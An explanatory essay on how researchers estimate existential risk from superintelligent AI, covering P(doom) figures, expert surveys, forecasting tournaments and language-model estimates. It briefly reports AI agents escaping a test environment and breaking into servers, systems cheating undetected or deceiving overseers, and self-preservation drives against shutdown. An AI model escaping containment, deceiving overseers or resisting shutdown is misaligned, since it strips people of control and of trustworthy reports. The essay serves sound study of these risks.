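# Methods for analysing existential risk from superintelligent AI and their limitations

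## What has to be estimated and why it is difficult

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will wipe out humanity or permanently end its power over its own future. No such catastrophe has been observed, so researchers cannot estimate its likelihood by counting past cases. Instead, they survey experts, run forecasting contests, write scenarios, split the question into chains of premises, and borrow methods engineers developed for analysing accidents.

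This specialist subject became a public dispute in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

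P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term apparently began in a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and spread widely in 2023. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called Hubinger's number "a hunch with a percent sign". The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence, but nobody has seen an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, dismissed such predictions as unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

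Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) responded by asking what a sensible estimate would look like.

### The endpoint, the deadline and the condition

A sensible estimate needs a definite event. Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than people in nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential catastrophe can end in three ways:

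- **Extinction:** everybody dies.
- **Unrecoverable collapse:** some people survive, but civilisation falls and they can never rebuild it.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people live on, perhaps even comfortably, but lose for good the power to decide their own future.

People discussing existential risk from AI often leave the outcome vague or mean different outcomes. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. In the week of Hubinger's post, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which could happen without extinction (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

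Christiano's own figures from 2023 show how much hangs on the wording. He gave about 50% to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% to an AI takeover. Narrowing the endpoint cuts the number by more than half. Both figures also assume that somebody builds powerful AI. To turn the 50% into a forecast for a calendar date, one multiplies:

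P(catastrophe by the date) = P(powerful AI by the date) × P(catastrophe by the date, given powerful AI by then)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone accepts the 50% and thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2036. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker systems, the chance of catastrophe is then at most 5% by 2030 and at most 30% by 2036. Both figures are probably lower, because the ten years after powerful AI arrives would not yet be over. So someone with a single set of beliefs could honestly report 50%, 20%, 30% or 5%.

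Not every gap between estimates can be explained this way. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill those billion people too, so it cannot be more likely over the same period. Hubinger disagrees with these forecasters, because he gives extinction a higher probability over a shorter period.

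Retellings also change an estimate's deadline and conditions. Shendruk moved Hubinger's deadline up to 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger thought current risks low, and attached the 10% to a future "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's widely quoted sentence contains no such condition. A 10% chance if safeguards fail to appear is a much milder claim than a 10% chance overall.

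### Risk as three questions

Risk analysts usually follow a scheme that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick published in 1981, which asks what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. A full answer is a table in which each row lists one way things could go wrong, its likelihood, and its consequence.

A P(doom) is the combined likelihood of all the worst rows in the table, without the table's other information. Two people may both say 10%, one thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, the other of an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Axios lists both scenarios under "doom", but the two people would spend money on quite different defences.

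### Frequencies and degrees of belief

"How likely" can refer to a frequency or a degree of belief, and in much of the September quarrel people used different meanings. A frequency is an observed rate, such as crashes per million flights. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. Shendruk contrasts P(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which rest on a century of records. Hubinger's 10% is indeed meaningless as a frequency, because it does not rest on an observed rate.

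Gold concedes that such probabilities, understood as degrees of belief, can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he objects that the public mistakes them for measurements. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of estimates of existential hazards, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) state that anyone who gives a degree of belief has to set out the reasons for it, so that others can challenge or update it. The lack of such reasons seems a better objection to the widely reported sentence, which gave a number and a deadline but no reasoning that a reader could check.

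Bayes' theorem is the rule for updating a belief on evidence. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose two people put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 10%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their estimates rise to about 2% and about 18%. Both have reasoned equally well, but their estimates remain far apart. In most sciences, further evidence would reduce the difference. Evidence about existential risk is sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues note, the starting estimate matters far more than usual.

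### Four difficulties for every method

**There are no past cases.** If an AI catastrophe had already killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so the absence of one from the record doesn't show whether the danger was large or small. Analysts of other hazards partly make up for missing cases by studying near misses. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the earth each year. About two centuries in three would pass without a strike, so an analyst who counted only the strikes in one century would probably estimate the danger as zero. Counting close passes as well can improve the estimate.

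AI may already have produced a near miss. In 2026 a group of AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton treats the episode as science fiction come true. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, blamed that summer's break-ins on weak containment rather than an inner drive towards autonomy, as 董 reported in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. An asteroid that narrowly misses Earth clearly belongs in the same class as those that hit, but an analyst needs a theory of how an AI catastrophe would unfold to say what the Hugging Face break-in was a near miss of.

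**The system may act on its own.** Unlike an asteroid, an advanced AI system might deceive its overseers or evade their safeguards, and this possibility makes evidence about its safety less reliable. 董 reports that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, warned that companies' current fixes may reward systems that cheat without getting caught. If he is right, a dangerous system would pass a safety test about as often as a safe one, so by Bayes' theorem a pass should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

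People disagree about whether AI systems have aims in the relevant sense. In January 2025, Gowers' main argument against worrying was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anybody. He now thinks specialists answered his arguments from that period long ago, though he remains very uncertain about the conclusion.

**The technology changes quickly.** By late 2026 the most advanced systems can plan over days or weeks, break into real computer networks and speed up AI research itself, and they gained much of that autonomy and hacking skill within about a year. Estimates therefore go out of date quickly. Hinton once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thinks it may come within ten, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the BBC interview. The problem is worst for methods that extrapolate from data, because they are reliable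 only if the processes that produced the old data still operate.

**Predictions alter behaviour.** A frightening forecast may prompt people to prevent what it describes. Within about a week of Coxon's resignation, the heads of several leading laboratories had called for slower development, and the warnings had intensified a fight in Washington over bills to restrain AI, which President Trump opposed. If humanity survives to 2036, that will not show that Hubinger was wrong, because people may have heeded his warning. Even if nobody had, an event he put at little more than 10% would probably not have happened.

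Beard and colleagues assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing risk about as much as they do now. They suspect that this assumption usually overstates future danger because it leaves out new safeguards, but they acknowledge that economic growth could make the world more fragile and cause the assumption to understate the danger instead.

Some people who give a probability of catastrophe care more about its effect on behaviour than its accuracy. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answers Huang that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something very serious could really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues similarly that experts' P(doom) figures may be nowhere near reality, but that readers should take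 them as reports of an emergency. This is a coherent way to use a number, but it gives up the claim that 10% is closer to the truth than 3% or 40%, and comparing AI with other dangers requires that claim.

### How the available methods compare

The review by Beard, Rowe and Fox remains a useful guide to the alternatives. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, from asteroids to pandemics, and judged the methods behind them by four criteria. *Rigour* is how well a method uses the limited evidence. *Uncertainty* is how well it handles doubt, including whether analysts can state their confidence and correct their biases. *Accessibility* is whether a small research group has the time and skill to apply it. *Utility* is whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

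| Method | What analysts do | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general premises, such as humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Toy models | Extrapolate from simple data, or multiply a few probabilities | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Work back from a failure to its combined causes | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
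| Bayesian networks | Map causes that depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Extend existing models, such as those of the climate | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Ask one person | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Combine many answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Give better forecasters more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
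| Enhanced elicitation | Train experts, or have them discuss and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Let people trade on outcomes | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is clearly best, and the three that rate highest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted models and enhanced elicitation) are all hard for a small group to carry out. The ratings are themselves informal expert judgements, and they cover only how well a method estimates the likelihood of a risk, not its severity. Of the sources reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues recommended more structured ways of combining expert opinion on AI in particular.

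A model and some data would not necessarily settle the estimate of the risk. The review describes two teams that estimated the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza. They used the same simple model, in which a laboratory infection has to coincide with a failure of biosecurity, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Critics of P(doom) are right that it is not based on data, but the pandemic researchers had data, and their assumptions still determined the result.

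### A number, a story or a structure of causes

The methods also differ in what they produce, which can matter more for a decision than their ratings. Surveys, forecasting contests, prediction markets and probabilistic risk models produce a number. This is useful to governments and funders, who must weigh AI against pandemics or nuclear war, and Beard and colleagues argue that setting such priorities requires quantification. Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation. But such a small change is hard to detect when informed people cannot agree whether the total probability is 1% or 50%.

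The stories that scenario writers produce can matter even when the numbers are good. Harford retells a case from the strategist Kees van der Heijden in which planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, and the company's future depended on that.

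Fault trees and Bayesian networks produce a structure of causes, to which analysts can add probabilities if they have them. Chains of premises are simpler and usually have a number on every link. STPA, a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control, produces a structure without probabilities. Analysts can use a structure to work out which safeguard would break the sequence of events, which a single estimate such as 10% doesn't show. Beard and colleagues consider this the particular value of fault trees and Bayesian networks, but warn that a diagram that leaves out something important about the real system can mislead decision-makers and give them false confidence.

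## Surveys of experts

The most direct way to quantify the risk is to ask people who might know. A survey is the simplest kind of expert elicitation, which means obtaining probabilities or rankings from specialists by a set procedure. Respondents answer alone, without the training, discussion or rewards for accuracy that forecasting tournaments and expert panels may add. The organisers must decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to combine thousands of answers into one figure, and each decision can change the result by a factor of two or more.

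The most quoted survey figure is that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. It comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey in full.

### Whom to ask

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, whether or not they had ever spoken about AI's dangers. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses. Selecting people by a fixed rule stops organisers from picking those whose views they already know, and lets outsiders calculate how many did not reply.

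The rule for choosing respondents is open to dispute. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the list left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. A bigger problem, which a longer list would not have solved, is that publishing AI research doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction. The risk depends partly on how governments, armies and companies would behave, and no single profession studies all of that. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors.

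### How to word the question

AI Impacts worded its question about catastrophe in four ways. Each person received the first version in the table below and one of the other three, chosen at random. "High-level machine intelligence" in the first version means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Outcome respondents had to judge | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
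|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

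The median estimate was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI, but 5% for extinction from AI advances in general. These medians are logically inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Much of the gap comes from respondents choosing round numbers. Hardly anyone gave a figure between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group answers at least 10%. The share who did so differed by only four percentage points between the two groups, and some of that difference may be due to chance. The medians therefore do not show that researchers become twice as worried when a question mentions loss of control.

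The difference between the first two versions is harder to explain. The mean answer was 9% for the first and 16.2% for the second. If anything, the first should have produced higher answers, because respondents had to assume that very powerful AI exists. But they also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and leaving room for the good ones may have lowered the highest answers. Some respondents may also not have considered disempowerment extremely bad.

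Wording had much larger effects on the survey's questions about timing. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. They gave the same chance of "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two should arrive at about the same time, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of almost 70 years. The question format also mattered. Respondents who had to name the year in which the chance would reach 50% gave a combined answer that put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The answers implied 34 years when respondents instead had to give the chance for a set of fixed years. Using these dates to turn a conditional estimate into a forecast for a given year carries the errors into the result.

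Also, respondents who think an event is very unlikely but possible may choose a small round number such as 5%, even if one in a million would be closer to what they believe. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of some rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so they may be less easily swayed, and those in the survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. But Grace and colleagues did not test whether examples of rare events would lower their respondents' answers.

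### Why the mean is three times the median

The 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A few high answers can raise the mean this far above the median. Suppose nine researchers answered 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 72%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by nine, about 16.2%, and the two highest answers make up more than three quarters of that sum. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 72%, the mean would fall to about 10% and the median would still be 5%.

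The real answers were just as lopsided. The middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which compares them with AI systems' answers.

The median of 5% better describes a typical researcher. However, a minister who has no idea which researcher is right, and treats each as equally likely to have the correct probability, should use the mean of 16%, because a small chance that the most worried researchers are right adds a lot to the total. Someone who thinks the very high answers are mostly confused would prefer the median. The choice depends on how much trust the researchers at the top of the range deserve, which cannot be determined from the survey.

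Researchers disagreed widely in the survey behind the January 2024 news headlines, which presented a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity as their shared belief. Individual respondents also often gave weight to both good and bad outcomes. On the question about long-run outcomes, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance.

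### Who replies

The response rate was 15%, which is not unusual for a large survey of specialists. A low rate distorts the results only if respondents and non-respondents hold different views, but the distortion can then be large. On the long-run question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among everyone invited, that share would be about 9% if all non-respondents would have given a probability below 5%, and about 94% if all of them would have given at least 5%. The replies alone can't narrow this range, so the organisers need other evidence that non-respondents hold similar views.

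The survey team tried to prevent differences between respondents and non-respondents. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that this raised the response rate substantially. The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation because she gets too many such emails, had guessed that busy senior people would tend not to respond. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average. But seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so the lower response rate among senior researchers probably did not change the result much.

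A more serious suspicion is that people who already fear AI are more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace replies to critics of the method, concedes that AI safety researchers probably do respond more often. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them only a little or very little, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence that the median is not due to respondents who were already very worried about AI, but weaker evidence about the mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

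Some people might also have left after opening the survey because they disliked the questions. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing. Even if all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, about 49% of the combined group would still have given 5% or more, so the median would barely change. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey, most of whom had little reason to know that it would ask about extinction.

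### Whether the question presupposes the threat

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought the survey was about how much people should worry, whereas the field needed careful analysis of each risk and policies to reduce it.

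Part of this objection can be checked against the table. Only the long-run question asks respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. The medians for the other three questions are as high or higher, so the assumption cannot have produced the 5%.

Dietterich argues more broadly that simply asking for a probability of extinction makes extinction seem like a real possibility. AI Impacts answers that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. That order should reduce the effect, but every respondent still had to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that many of them had hardly considered. In the same survey, 55% of the people asked said that public concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can give a 5% chance of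 disaster when asked and still think that most public concern is misguided.

Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the funding is paid to respondents to reduce bias. The method is also public, and the calculations above use the organisers' own figures.

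Grace's main defence of the survey is that it refuted the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. This holds even if the estimates are poor, because the claim is about what researchers believe. Grace agrees that the numbers, including the 5% figure, are only rough estimates of the true risk.

### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London that asked researchers about their concerns without asking for probabilities. The paper argues that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"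 Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer.

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

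This is consistent with the AI Impacts figure, because the 3.4% is a share of people's main worries and the 5% is a probability. A researcher who is certain that misinformation will get worse and gives extinction a 5% chance could reasonably name misinformation as their main worry. AI Impacts found a similar order of concerns when it asked about eleven possible harms. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

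The size of the existential category also depends on how the team drew its boundaries. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, gives the full list of categories. It counts alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under disempowerment reads "Eventual disempowerment of humans as the agency, capability, and generality of AI systems increases", which many people would call an existential worry. Adding these three categories to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Not every answer in them is about catastrophe, so a fair figure is probably between 3% and 10%.

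Non-response is a bigger problem in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues than in the AI Impacts survey. They offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on another survey of researchers, published in November 2026, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts respondents had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the questions differed and the mix of respondents may have too. A majority for slowing down also can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Someone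 who puts the risk at 2% might support a slowdown because they think that is far too high for any technology, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one because a rival country would pull ahead.

### Asking people who work on the risk

Surveys can also question people who study existential risk professionally, rather than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in that field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

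Some of this gap arises because the question covered catastrophes from any cause, not only AI. Respondents also interpreted it in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans no longer existed in their current form.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the participants were selected. People who think the risk is tiny seldom build a career on reducing it, and the organisers chose whom to invite. One critic who knew the community estimated that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. But they have also spent far more time on the question than a typical machine learning researcher, and may have learned something. A survey of them cannot separate the two explanations, because the same 25%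 would result whether they had reached an accurate estimate through study or had entered the field because they already believed the risk was high.

A survey at Harvard illustrates how strongly the selection of respondents can affect results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to people attending a talk by Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents chose from seven ranges and had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range about an hour later.

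The jump in the median overstates the talk's effect, since most people did not change their answer and the mean rose by only about six percentage points. But of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Estimates that a single talk can change this easily probably rest on little prior reasoning. Many respondents to the AI Impacts survey had thought just as little about the subject and had heard no arguments before answering.

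### Asking why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigated why experts' estimates of existential risk from AI differ. The survey was sent to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

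The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the other saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation. Overall, 51% agreed that such drives will emerge, and 35% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving system.

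Answers that show why experts disagree are more useful than another set of probabilities, because they identify something to investigate. Two researchers who know only that their estimates are 1% and 30% don't know what evidence to look for. If they learn that they disagree because one thinks people can always switch AI off, they can look for evidence about how an advanced system might prevent this.

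Field also found that many experts did not know the basic arguments. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. In the detailed results, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit those results.) The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that explaining the concepts clearly should come first.

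There is little evidence that ignorance causes complacency. People who find the arguments silly have little reason to learn the vocabulary, so the lack of concern could just as well come first. The group also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they were far more worried than the rest. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" may therefore partly be a sign of belonging to the safety community.

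### Asking language models

In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. Each model answered five times at every available reasoning-length setting. At the default settings the median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. When asked for the most likely cause of such a catastrophe, the models gave loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

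Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, although they appear to show a strong consensus. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the AI Impacts results and many articles about them. Models trained on the same published figures will agree even if those figures are wrong. Of the explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Developers also train their models to give measured answers to controversial questions, which could push the estimates closer together.

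A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. Suppose *n* estimates are all equally reliable, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.5, their average is worth about two independent opinions. Nobody knows the real correlation, but 0.5 does not seem too high for models that share so much training text. The formula also applies to people. If the errors of 1,321 researchers had a correlation of only 0.1, because they read the same papers and news, their average would be worth about ten independent opinions. A large survey therefore gives a very precise measure of what researchers think, but not an equally precise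 estimate of the risk.

In Kauk's data, more expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as copying. More expensive models are usually more capable, and more capable models may draw on more than the published polls. But they may also reproduce the writing of worried specialists more faithfully, and price is only a rough guide to capability.

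### What surveys leave out

The AI Impacts survey did not ask respondents to justify their predictions, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis before they answer. One respondent may enter 5% because they expect powerful AI soon but trust the safeguards, while another may enter 5% because they distrust the safeguards but think powerful AI is far off. News of a breakthrough in AI capabilities should alarm the second respondent far more than the first, even though both gave the same answer.

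The questions about extinction also leave out the steps that would lead to it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it because it asked about extinction without specifying any mechanism. AI Impacts did ask about some of these steps. For instance, respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance. That trait is central to a leading argument for extinction risk, but respondents did not have to say how their estimate of extinction would change if it appeared.

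It is also unclear whether the respondents are good at this kind of prediction. Grace and colleagues note that subject experts have often forecast poorly, and their own survey results give some reason to doubt the respondents' accuracy. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before other forecasters had predicted.

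Analysts can test the extinction estimates only partly and indirectly, by checking the same respondents' shorter-term forecasts. The 2023 survey also asked when AI would manage 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to fixing security flaws in software. As a group, respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. As those dates pass, analysts can check whether the respondents who predicted AI progress well gave higher or lower extinction estimates than the others. The comparison would give some evidence of how well respondents understand the technology, but not of how well they can judge how companies and governments will use it.

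## Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels

Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels are meant to produce more carefully considered estimates than surveys do. Organisers may pay participants for accuracy, ask them for written reasons, let them debate each other, and have them answer again over several rounds.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest such exercise on existential risk. It put 172 questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The superforecasters had been among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments, mainly on political and economic questions with answers due within a year or two.

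The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then compared views in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they saw other teams' arguments and made their final forecasts. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made, and FRI gave prizes for good rationales, according to Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with FRI.

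### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check in time

Ordinary tournaments reward accuracy with a formula such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

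Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about extinction by 2100. The answer will come too late to motivate anyone. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction either, so the most profitable forecast is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the error. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters can then learn their scores within days, even on a question about events decades away.

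Karger, Monrad and colleagues use an example to show how rewarding forecasters for guessing each other's guesses could lead them to the truth. Three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of the three matching answers is stable, because nobody gains by changing theirs alone, so all three might say 0 to avoid the work. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by doing it as well, and 500 million becomes the only stable answer.

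The argument assumes that people who work hard on the question will reach the same answer. That is plausible for many forecasting questions but not for human extinction from AI, where careful people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A forecaster who expects the other group to be biased can win by predicting its bias. Karger and colleagues answer that organisers should recruit people with good forecasting records, who are unlikely to share a large bias. However, those records come from short-range questions.

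Forecasters might also ignore something they know if they think the other group doesn't know it. The remedy is large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. This remedy should work better for articles than for ways of thinking about AI, which people can't look up.

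Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives on questions with checkable answers. Those rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded under an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but the experiment could not test whether trying improves accuracy when the event is 80 years away.

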